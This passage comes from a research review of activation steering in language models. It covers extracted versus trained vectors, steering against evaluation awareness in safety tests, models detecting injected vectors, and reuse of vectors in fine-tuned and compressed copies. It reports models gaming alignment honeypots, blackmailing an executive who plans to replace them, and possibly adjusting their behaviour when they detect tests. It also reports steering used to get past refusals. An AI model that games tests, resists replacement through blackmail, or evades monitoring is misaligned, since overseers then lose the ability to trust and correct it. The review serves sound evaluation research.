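which is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose one behaviour has two contrast pairs, with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another has (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both averages are (1, 0), so both behaviours get the same steering vector. The cosines are 0.995 for the first behaviour and only 0.45 for the second, because its pairs differ mostly in a direction that cancels out. The vector describes every pair of the first behaviour well and neither pair of the second.

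The other measurement is separability. Project every activation onto the line through the two averages, and see whether the examples with the behaviour and those without it form distinct groups along that line. A common way to express this is

d′ = (mean with − mean without) / (standard deviation within the groups).

If the means are 4 apart and the standard deviation is 1, the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 4, many examples without the behaviour are further along the line than examples with it, so pushing an activation along the line doesn't clearly move it from one group to the other.

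Both measurements use activations the researcher has already recorded, so the researcher can use them to flag a doubtful vector before generating any steered answers. But the evidence for them consists of correlations across behaviours on one old model, and a good value doesn't guarantee that a vector will work.

Braun also tried seven prompt formats for computing each vector. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that steered badly with one format tended to steer badly with the others. Rewording the contrast pairs is therefore unlikely to fix a vector that steers badly. A result from Gröger and colleagues may help explain why different directions worked about equally well. Their trained vectors typically kept 90% of their effect when rotated by up to 34°, so two vectors could sit 34° from the best direction on opposite sides,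 68° apart, and both still work.

### Extracted and trained vectors

All the vectors so far come from comparing activations. A researcher can instead train a vector by starting with arbitrary numbers and adjusting them until the model gives the desired answers to a set of examples. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer this way without changing the model's parameters. Each trained vector is the same for every input and token, so adding it is ordinary steering.

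They tested nine behaviours on 18 models from seven families. Four are traits that every answer must show, such as a given language, persona or format. Three are transformations, which apply a simple rule to the input, such as returning its last word. Two are arbitrary codes, a letter cipher and a lookup table, that a model can only learn from the examples. The score, called adherence, measures how well new answers show the target behaviour.

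| Behaviours | Trained vector | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Traits (4) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Transformations (3) | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary codes (2) | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The right-hand column gives the best result from three methods: the difference of means, the leading principal component of the same differences, and a vector taken from the activations produced by worked examples in the prompt. The researchers tuned the steering strength on separate prompts.

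The overall fourfold gap overstates the disadvantage for the usual applications of steering, because it includes tasks such as letter ciphers, which few people want a steering vector for. On traits, which most resemble the moods and personas of the 512-concept test, the trained vector does a little over twice as well, but it still reaches only 0.45.

The trained vector scored 0.87 at making the model return the last word of its input, so a suitable fixed vector exists in most of these cases, but extraction doesn't find it. A fixed vector can produce answers that vary with the input because later layers combine it with what the model has read.

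Gröger and colleagues also found that LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, kept 83% of its benefit when active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when active only while the model wrote the answer. This result comes from six tasks and a technique other than steering, but it suggests that researchers who add their vectors only during the answer may be missing most of the possible effect.

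### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, and it did better in two studies. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that plain prompting beat every other method, fine-tuning came second, and steering with sparse autoencoder features was not competitive. *Mind the Coherence Gap* reports much the same for Auto Steer, Goodfire's feature-steering method, in a test with ten goals and 30 prompts on two Llama models. Simple instructions produced the desired behaviour strongly without making the answers less coherent, while Auto Steer produced it less strongly and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining Auto Steer with a prompt worked better than using Auto Steer alone.

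Most of the 512 concepts are also things a model will do on request. The training prompts for their vectors contain an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the vector captures how that instruction changes the activations. A user could put the instruction in the prompt instead. Success on these concepts shows that the internal directions exist and have an effect, but gives little reason to prefer steering to prompting in practice.

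Steering is more useful when asking the model doesn't work. A model with safety training won't stop refusing harmful requests just because someone asks it to, but Davarmanesh and colleagues got models to answer them by steering against refusal. Some prompts also do this, but they take effort to find and often work only for particular questions. According to UC San Diego, steering also improved performance on some narrow tasks, such as translating Python into C++.

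Fine-tuning is the stronger competitor, but trained vectors matched LoRA on average when Gröger and colleagues compared them on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. The 18 models averaged 0.620 without adaptation, 0.746 with trained vectors, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.718 with full fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors have about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which a fixed vector could easily supply. On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, trained vectors scored 0.87 and difference-of-means vectors scored 0.21, so steering's poor reputation on that benchmark is due at least partly to how people extract the vectors.

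Training a vector is less convenient than computing a difference of means, which requires a few hundred prompts and one pass over each. Training requires examples of the desired answers and repeated passes through the model to compute gradients.

### Why the success rates differ so much

The 95% reported by Davarmanesh and colleagues and the 0.17 reported by Gröger and colleagues come from different behaviours and different extraction methods. The higher figure is for moods, fears and personas that a one-sentence instruction can evoke, and the method behind it picks a token for each layer and weights the examples. Gröger and colleagues tested nine behaviours, including ciphers and text transformations, with three simpler methods, none of them the Recursive Feature Machine. Nobody has yet run the tuned method on those nine behaviours, so 0.17 is a fair estimate for standard methods on a demanding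 set of behaviours, but not an upper limit on what extraction can achieve.

Braun concludes that vectors are unreliable because a single straight direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. The trained vectors count against this as a general explanation, since they are also fixed directions and succeed where extracted ones fail. But Gröger and colleagues used a vector at every layer and tested different behaviours on newer models, and with a score of only 0.45 on traits, Braun's explanation could still account for much of the failure. Training vectors for Braun's 36 behaviours would help to settle the question. If they still pushed some prompts the wrong way, the problem would be the fixed direction; otherwise, it would be the averaging used to extract vectors.

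For tests on copies and later models, a trained or carefully tuned vector is a better starting point than a plain average. If a plain average scores 0.2 on its own model, its effect is so small that random variation between prompts could be mistaken for the effect surviving or being lost.

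## Steering as a safety test, and models that notice it

Safety testing is one use of steering that a prompt can't easily replace. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and telling it that nobody is testing it might only make it more suspicious. Evaluators therefore use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's internal or stated recognition of a test, and check whether its behaviour gets worse. If a model avoided blackmail only because it thought the scenario was a test, it should resort to blackmail once that recognition is suppressed.

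This reasoning holds only if the vector suppresses the recognition and does little else, and if the model doesn't react to the steering itself. Work on open-weights models has raised doubts about both conditions.

### Recognition in the activations

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also classified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represents those evaluations as artificial. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the signal changes with model size.

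Models often don't say that they might be in a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weights models on scenarios that give an AI agent an opportunity to do harm, and most of them almost never said so. Their awareness depended much more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the system prompt no longer included instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking.

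A direction that detects tests may still have little to do with how the model behaves in them. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* used the difference of means to compute an evaluation direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given one evaluation prompt and one deployment prompt, the direction ranks them correctly about 81% of the time, but it does not predict which questions the model deliberately gets wrong. A good probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that steering along the probe's direction will reveal anything.

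Less test awareness does not always lead to worse behaviour either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed test awareness in open-weights reasoning models by writing a probe's direction into their parameters. The effects on behaviour differed between models in size and direction.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model with a known answer

The method became widely known through Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in autumn 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic's researchers found the model had become increasingly aware of evaluations. They identified features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to this awareness, and steered against some of them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, discusses the experiment in *Eval Awareness is Becoming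 a Problem*.

His own group had edited the statements about being in a test in a model's written reasoning, and the model's covert behaviour changed clearly but not completely. One of his explanations is that removing the visible statements leaves some hidden awareness in place. Steering might reach that awareness because it acts on the activations rather than the text.

Anthropic used steering again in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the model's evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Awareness of the test may have been reducing this behaviour, but the steering vector might also have weakened something else, such as the model's ability to recognise a harmful request.

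Nobody knows how a model like Claude would behave if it were certain it was dealing with real users, so nobody can check whether steering produces that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (posted in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently under evaluation. They therefore knew how the steered model should behave.

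Suppose such a model shows a trained habit in 80% of tests and 10% of ordinary conversations. If steering lowers the rate in tests to 10%, it has recovered the deployed behaviour. If the rate falls only to 45%, steering has closed half the gap. If it falls to 0%, below the rate in ordinary conversations, the vector is probably suppressing the habit directly.

Steering made the model act as if it were deployed, which shows that the method can work. But a difference between test and deployment behavior that researchers have planted may be easier to remove than one that develops during ordinary training. A difference that develops in training may involve several cues, and it may share activation directions with caution, honesty or the model's representation of who is reading.

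### GLM-5 and the bookshelf

The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026. About a month later, Joseph Bloom's Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute published *We found an open weight model that games alignment honeypots*. GLM-5 showed signs of adjusting its behaviour when given honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. The team then applied Anthropic's steering method to GLM-5 in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The Institute built vLLM-Lens to handle very large models such as GLM-5.

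The test was Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment blackmail scenario. The model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the messages that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair, and the researchers count how often it does.

The most detailed account of the comparison vectors is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary. It is a weak source and gives no blackmail rates. According to the summary, the team added vectors at all layers at once, as Anthropic had done, and used Anthropic's contrast pairs, which pair descriptions of an evaluation with descriptions of a deployment. The team also tested the steered model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and BFCL, a test of software tool use, to check that steering had not simply broken it.

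The team compared these vectors with others from sentence pairs unrelated to testing or ethics, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as an evaluation vector labelled with Hua's name. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf. Steering toward the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model's output often mentioned being in an evaluation.

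The effects were also hard to predict from the steering strength, because increasing it could push behaviour first one way and then the other. Some vectors made GLM-5 mention evaluations less and also misbehave less in the answers that didn't mention them. If awareness of being evaluated were all that restrained the model, suppressing it should not have reduced misbehaviour.

The team also tried two vectors that leave the model aware that it is being evaluated but change the purpose it attributes to the evaluation, such as testing its abilities instead of its safety. In preliminary results, these were at least as effective as the vectors that reduce awareness. That is promising, but these vectors also need to be tested against comparison vectors.

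### Kimi K2.5 and stated suspicion

The Institute also ran the blackmail scenario on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. In about 25% of runs, the model stated that it might be in an evaluation. It was about as likely to resort to blackmail in those runs as in the others.

Kimi K2.5 may suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Or it may recognise the test in every run and only sometimes say so, in which case the two groups of runs don't differ in awareness. Researchers who used a different scenario, built around a funding email, also found no difference in behaviour between the groups, but the model stated a suspicion in only about 7% of runs. If it fully recognised both tests, it is odd that it mentioned the first so much more often. A more realistic scenario may give the model more to work out, so the question of whether it is being tested comes up more often in its reasoning.

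*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* tested whether eight open-weights reasoning models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, behave differently when they express awareness of being evaluated. The researchers inserted statements of this awareness into the models' written reasoning, removed existing ones, and compared runs that naturally had them with runs that did not. Behaviour differed little across four benchmarks. The researchers conclude that stated awareness poses less of a risk than people had assumed, but acknowledge that unstated awareness could have a larger effect.

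Later versions of both models may differ. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's scenarios and scored models on whether they recognised the test and adjusted their answers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. These scores and the Institute's 25% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Kimi became more aware between versions.

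### Why comparison vectors are needed

A comparison vector shows how much behaviour changes when researchers disturb a model in a way unrelated to their hypothesis. Suppose a model blackmails in 20% of unsteered runs, and a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness raises this to 50%. If five comparison vectors give 17%, 19%, 20%, 22% and 24%, the rise to 50% needs an explanation specific to evaluation awareness. If they give 5%, 15%, 22%, 30% and 55%, it doesn't, because an unrelated vector raised the rate even further.

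A single comparison vector is not enough, because an evaluation vector that was no different in kind would still have the larger effect half the time. With k comparison vectors, the chance that such a vector would have the largest effect is 1/(k + 1), so researchers need 19 comparison vectors to bring this down to 5%.

The choice of control vector also matters. Anthropic used random vectors, but most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. The difference between two real sentences lies among the directions the model uses, so later layers are more likely to respond to it. Even a minimal pair such as "top" and "bottom" differs in more than shelf height, since people also use these words for rank, quality and success. Adding the vector at every layer gives these associations many chances to affect the answer.

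Steering might also change behaviour by making the model less capable, because blackmail takes some planning. Researchers could address this by choosing comparison vectors that have the same length as the steering vector and reduce ability on other tasks by the same amount.

Even a vector with a clear effect can be hard to interpret, because a vector computed by subtraction points toward one concept and away from another. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports that steering toward the idea of an automated grader increased misaligned behaviour. But that vector also points away from the idea that a person will review the answer. Steering with a separate vector for human grading reduced misalignment in the blackmail scenario. The worse behaviour may therefore come from the absence of a human reader and have little to do with automation.

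The bookshelf result means that an evaluator who steers against evaluation awareness and sees more blackmail can't conclude that awareness had been preventing it, unless comparison vectors have a much smaller effect. An evaluator who sees no change also can't conclude that the model isn't gaming the test, because the vector may have failed to suppress the model's awareness of the test, or may have had two effects that cancelled out. This makes it hard to use steering to put an upper limit on how much evaluation awareness affects a safety score.

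Despite this result, GLM-5 may still have evaluation awareness, and that awareness may still affect its behaviour. The result doesn't affect evidence from methods other than steering, such as the signs of gaming in the team's earlier post. Smith says the team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming. A small internal change was also enough to make GLM-5 blackmail, so its good behaviour in this scenario is not very stable.

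### What untrained models report

The other condition is that the model doesn't react to the steering itself. The model might report the steering, correct for its effect on the answer, or take it as a sign of a test. Researchers have looked most closely for reports of the steering.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed any. He added a vector for a concept in some trials and nothing in others. When he added a vector for text in all capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named it. It did so before the vector had affected any of its words, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Some other models also did this, but less often. The models may have made up much of what they said beyond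 detecting and naming the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open-weights models can also detect steering vectors, at moderate rates and with no false positives, across a range of prompts and dialogue formats. It also found that the models don't report steering merely because some vectors make them more likely to say "yes".

The mechanism seems to involve two kinds of features. Some, in the layers after the injection, respond to the disturbance. Others keep the model's answer at "no" until enough of the first kind are active. Base models lack this circuit, so it must develop during the training that turns them into assistants. Removing the directions involved in refusal improved detection by 53%, and adding a trained vector improved it by 75% on new concepts. Neither change meaningfully increased false positives. Without these changes, a model's reports therefore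 understate what it can detect.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept into the earlier part of a conversation and then asked the model about it. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the model's middle layers, which faded in the final ones. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

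They also measured how much information the model's answer gave about which of nine concepts they had injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the roughly 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) that perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give.

### Training a model to report the vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to notice steering. They computed a vector for each of 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation for 152 everyday words from the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about London". They added each vector at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and only at the last token of the prompt. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the vector and name its concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The rest had either random noise of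 the same length or no injection, so the model also learned not to report a concept when there was none.

They expected this to work because a simple weighted sum can detect a fixed vector. If activations vary from prompt to prompt with covariance Σ, the strength of the signal relative to the ordinary variation is

SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

If two vectors have length 1, and activations have a variance of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, their signals are 0.5α and 2α. The second is four times easier to detect because ordinary prompts rarely move the activation in that direction. The formula also predicts that detection will rise sharply above some strength. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

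The table shows results for 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The last two columns show the success rate, averaged over six steering strengths, when Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered the models toward a plausible wrong answer on 150 factual questions.

| Model | Detects the vector, before training | After | Gives the wrong answer, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
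| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

No model gave a false positive on unsteered prompts in the main test, although Gemma did so 4% to 6% of the time in a separate test of token positions. The best model named the right concept in 71.2% of trials.

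The training made Gemma much worse at other tasks. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so the experiment is best read as proof that a model can quickly learn to detect steering.

The trained Gemma detector recognises only certain directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested it on vectors of equal length from other extraction methods. It detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training method's vectors, but at most 9% of those below 0.3, including vectors from principal components. It correctly dismissed 94% of random vectors.

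If a model can detect an evaluation vector but not a random comparison vector, the random vector doesn't control for whatever reaction the model may have to being steered. Vectors from unrelated contrast pairs are a better control because they are extracted the same way as the evaluation vector, so the model is more likely to detect both or neither.

### Detection without resistance

All five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions became easier to steer after learning to detect steering. This is partly because the trained models stayed fluent when steered, and often gave the wrong answer that the steering was meant to produce. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as that wrong answer.

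The training also weakened safety. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after. When the researchers added a vector for compliance, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every steering strength.

The internal mechanism suggests that detection didn't help because the signal leads to a report at the end of the model but isn't used to undo the vector's effect on the answer. In Gemma, vectors for different concepts start out pointing in different directions, and later layers gradually turn their effects toward a single direction that leads the model to report an injection. The cosine similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vector is added, to about 0.75 at layer 41. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used a fitted function to predict the final change, then added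 it directly at layer 41. This gave almost the same probability of a report as ordinary steering (0.503 against 0.502), while adding the original vector there gave only 0.326.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did find some resistance when they used sparse autoencoder features to steer models off the topic of a question. Sometimes a model interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, although the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models did it less often.

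A model that has written a few sentences on the right topic might stay on it simply because it is continuing its own text. McKenzie and colleagues found that this doesn't fully explain the recovery. They also made recoveries more common, either with suitable prompts or by fine-tuning on examples of self-correction.

But a model that says "that's not right" is commenting on its answer, and may have no information about the steering. An answer about the wrong topic is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness doesn't usually produce an obvious one, so this kind of recovery would be less likely to interfere with it. Recovery could protect a model against malicious steering, but it could equally undo steering that makes the model safer, because the model can't tell the two apart.

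### Taking the edit as a sign of a test

Developers, researchers and evaluators steer models far more often than ordinary users do, so a model that detects a steering vector has some reason to infer that it is in an experiment. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model could then adjust its answers strategically, and that tests based on steering may be reliable only for a limited time. None of the detection experiments tested whether models do this. Researchers asked the models directly about injected vectors, and the models had no reason to hide anything.

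The closest evidence that a model notices steering comes from the bookshelf vector, which made GLM-5 write that it was in an evaluation, although the sentences used to build the vector don't mention one. If GLM-5 were reacting to the steering itself, both directions should have had this effect, but only the top-shelf direction did, while the bottom-shelf direction led to blackmail. More likely, the vector overlaps with something associated with evaluations in the model.

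Researchers could test directly whether an open-weights model treats steering as a sign that it is being tested. They could choose vectors unrelated to evaluation, some that the model detects and some that it doesn't, then add and subtract each one while measuring evaluation awareness with a probe in a later layer. The vectors would need to be at right angles to the probe's direction, since otherwise they could change its reading without changing the model's awareness. If awareness rose with the detected vectors, whether they were added or subtracted, but not with the undetected ones, the model would be treating the edit as a sign of a test. A fine-tuned copy or a successor would need a new test, because several models learned to detect steering after only a few rounds of training.

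## Reusing a vector unchanged in fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many people who use a released model run a modified copy of it, such as one compressed to fit their hardware or fine-tuned for a particular job. A vector computed on the original can often steer these copies without conversion, though how well it works depends on what the copy's makers changed.

### Why the old coordinates still apply

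The 1,000th entry of an activation has a meaning only because some layers write to it and later layers read it in a matching way. When a developer trains a new model, its parameters start as random numbers, and training produces an arrangement particular to that model. Fine-tuning starts with layers that already match each other. Moving a concept to different entries would require changing every layer that writes or reads it together, and the model would be no better at its task afterwards, so ordinary fine-tuning does not favor such a change.

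*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay very close to their pretrained versions in parameter space. It also cites evidence that some directions for behaviour are the same in a base model and its instruction-trained version.

Compression is simpler than fine-tuning because it involves no new learning. It rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values, only 16 in a four-bit format. The rounding errors make the activations less precise but don't reorganize the model's representations.

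### Comparing the old vector with a fresh one

A researcher can check whether a direction has survived in a copy by re-extracting the vector there, with the same contrast pairs and layer, and taking the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. For example, if the original model's vector is (0.8, 0, 0.4) and the copy's is (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the cosine similarity is 0.72 / (0.894 × 0.831), or about 0.97, so the vectors are about 14° apart.

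Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 would be far above chance. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can give unrelated vectors a higher cosine than random directions have. Vectors for unrelated properties are therefore a better baseline than random ones. It also helps to compare vectors computed on the original model from different contrast pairs, since a copy's vector should not be expected to match the original's more closely than those vectors match each other.

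But the cosine only compares the old and fresh vectors, and steering also depends on what later layers do with the vector. Suppose a later layer detects a property with the weighted sum w · h. Steering changes that sum by α(w · v). With v = (0.8, 0, 0.4) and w = (1, 0, 0), the change is 0.8α. If fine-tuning turns w into (0.5, 0, −1), steering no longer changes the sum, even if the fresh vector is identical to the old one and the cosine is 1.

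Backtracking, the habit of stopping partway through an argument to try another approach, is a similar case. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They computed a backtracking vector from each model, using activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the change of course. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.74.

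Both vectors increased the reasoning model's backtracking by about the same amount, measured by how often it wrote words such as "wait". Neither had this effect on the base model, even the one taken from that model. Ward and colleagues think the direction represents a more abstract concept that the reasoning model learned to use as a cue for backtracking. According to the logit lens, the base model's vector doesn't simply make the word "wait" more likely. They tested only one reasoning model, and backtracking also occurred when the direction was absent, so the direction is only part of the mechanism.

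A low cosine similarity isn't conclusive either, since Braun's differently formatted prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Cosine similarity is an easy first check, but anyone relying on a reused vector has to steer the copy with the old vector, a fresh one and some comparison vectors, and compare each result with the unsteered copy.

### Compressed copies

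In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed vectors for sentiment and answer length on open-weights models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using each model at full precision and compressed to eight bits (INT8) and four bits (NF4). The vectors from the INT8 copies had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with the full-precision ones, and those from the NF4 copies had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors changed the most and Gemma-2-9B's the least. The lowest cosine, 0.945, corresponds to an angle of 19°, well within the 34° at which Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors typically kept 90% of their effect.

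Bhandari and Wade extracted a new vector from each copy before steering it, so their behavioural results concern re-extracted vectors rather than reused ones. Compressed copies needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision steering strength to produce the same change in sentiment, with no consistent direction. Bhandari and Wade also compared how much accuracy each copy lost on GSM8K math problems when steered to the same effect on sentiment. Averaged over three models, INT8 copies lost 1.0 percentage point less than full-precision models, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 more. For NF4 copies, the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 more, which is too wide to show whether compression affects the loss.

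Compression sometimes reduces accuracy more than steering does. Without a steering vector, Mistral-7B scored 54.5% on GSM8K at full precision and 36.5% in NF4. Someone who compared a steered NF4 copy with the unsteered full-precision original would wrongly attribute that 18-point drop to the vector.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran a more direct test by moving full-precision vectors to NF4 copies of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The goal was to make the models' continuations of web text less toxic. Makarov used the plain difference of means and several versions of a method that sorts toxic activations into clusters and steers each token according to the clusters it resembles.

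NF4 compression moved the plain vector by 11% to 13% of its length, which can turn it by at most about 7.5° (a cosine of at least 0.99). Makarov compared transferring the full-precision version with computing a new one on the compressed copy. For the plain vector and two of the three clustered versions, toxicity did not differ significantly at any of three steering strengths on either model. For the third clustered version, the newly computed one left significantly more toxicity in four of six comparisons, but refitting that version at full precision also changes it a lot.

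Makarov points out that finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. The 95% intervals limit the possible loss to 14% of the toxicity that the plain vector leaves. At a strength of 3, that vector removes 76% to 85% of the toxicity, so the loss would be at most about 2% to 3% of the unsteered model's toxicity.

This is good evidence that a vector survives four-bit compression, but it covers one behaviour, two small models and continuations of at most 50 tokens. Both papers used the same compression library, bitsandbytes. Other four-bit methods round differently, and two- or three-bit formats would disturb the activations more. Readjusting the strength on the compressed copy is also safest when a vector works only within a narrow range of strengths. In Bhandari and Wade's tests of answer length, Mistral worked properly only at strengths between −4 and 4, and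 steering any of the models too far toward short answers made it return nothing. Compression hardly changed the strengths at which these failures began.

### Instruction-trained copies

Instruction training, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behaviour, and its effect on a direction depends on whether it targeted the behaviour that direction represents. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their instruction-trained versions, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both versions, and either version's direction could be used to intervene on the other. The refusal direction differed between the versions, and although a vector from the instruction-trained model worked in the base model, a vector from the base model had limited effect in the instruction-trained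 one.

A likely reason is that a model learns to represent truth from ordinary text, whereas developers later train it to refuse harmful requests. If so, a refusal vector would be most likely to fail in copies that people have fine-tuned to stop refusing. The direction in which a vector will transfer is less clear. The backtracking vector from the base model worked in the fine-tuned model, but the refusal vector from the base model mostly didn't.

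Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues measured how much of a vector's benefit survives such a move in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). They trained vectors at every layer to improve math performance, then swapped them among related Qwen2.5 models and between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each swap as

gain kept = (score with borrowed vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors).

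Most swaps helped, but a base model usually lost more than half of the gain it got from its own vectors. Three base models kept between 0.28 and 0.38 of that gain when they used vectors from their instruction-trained versions. With vectors from a math-trained version, the figure was 0.32 in one Qwen family and 0.74 in another. If a model's own vectors raised its score from 40% to 60%, a value of 0.38 would mean that the other version's vectors raised it to 47.6%.

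These losses are much larger than the small rotations under compression would suggest. Besides the extra training, the way the vectors were made may be partly responsible. A set of trained vectors, one per layer, can rely more on details of how a particular model's layers work together than a plain average at one layer can. Trained vectors are the better choice on the source model, but they may not transfer better.

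### One vector, three reasoning models

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce second-guessing in small reasoning models. They had their source model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solve 100 math problems and used words such as "wait" to find 541 places where it seemed to reflect or change its approach. They then restarted the model ten times from the same text at each place, and kept only the 36 places where the behaviour returned at least eight times.

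They subtracted the average activation at ordinary steps from the average at these places, and removed four directions associated with the content of the questions. They then subtracted the resulting vector at layer 20 of 28 whenever the model began a new paragraph of reasoning. They used the same vector unchanged on Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. The table shows results on the 500 MATH-500 problems. The lengths are average word counts, although the column in the paper's own table refers to tokens.

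| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Words, unsteered | Words, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 78.4% | 1,547 | 1,008 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% | 1,660 | 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% | 1,323 | 1,016 |

The vector raised accuracy by 15.4 points on Nemotron and 8.6 on DeepScaleR, compared with 17.6 on the source model. The smaller gains in the abstract, 5 and 6 points for the two targets, are relative to a vector from an earlier method, SEAL. Use of words associated with reflection also fell by roughly half on both targets.

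DeepScaleR's smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that the vector transferred badly, since DeepScaleR had the highest unsteered score and so had less room to improve. Zhuang and colleagues didn't compare the borrowed vector with one extracted from either target model, so it's unknown how much of the possible effect the borrowed vector kept.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the 4,096-token limit on each answer. A model that second-guesses itself for too long reaches the limit before it answers, so shortening its reasoning helps even if the reasoning is no better. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same method raised the source model's accuracy from 18.2% to 50.4%. With a much higher limit, the gain might be smaller than in the table. The shorter answers are still good evidence that the vector has its intended effect in all three models.

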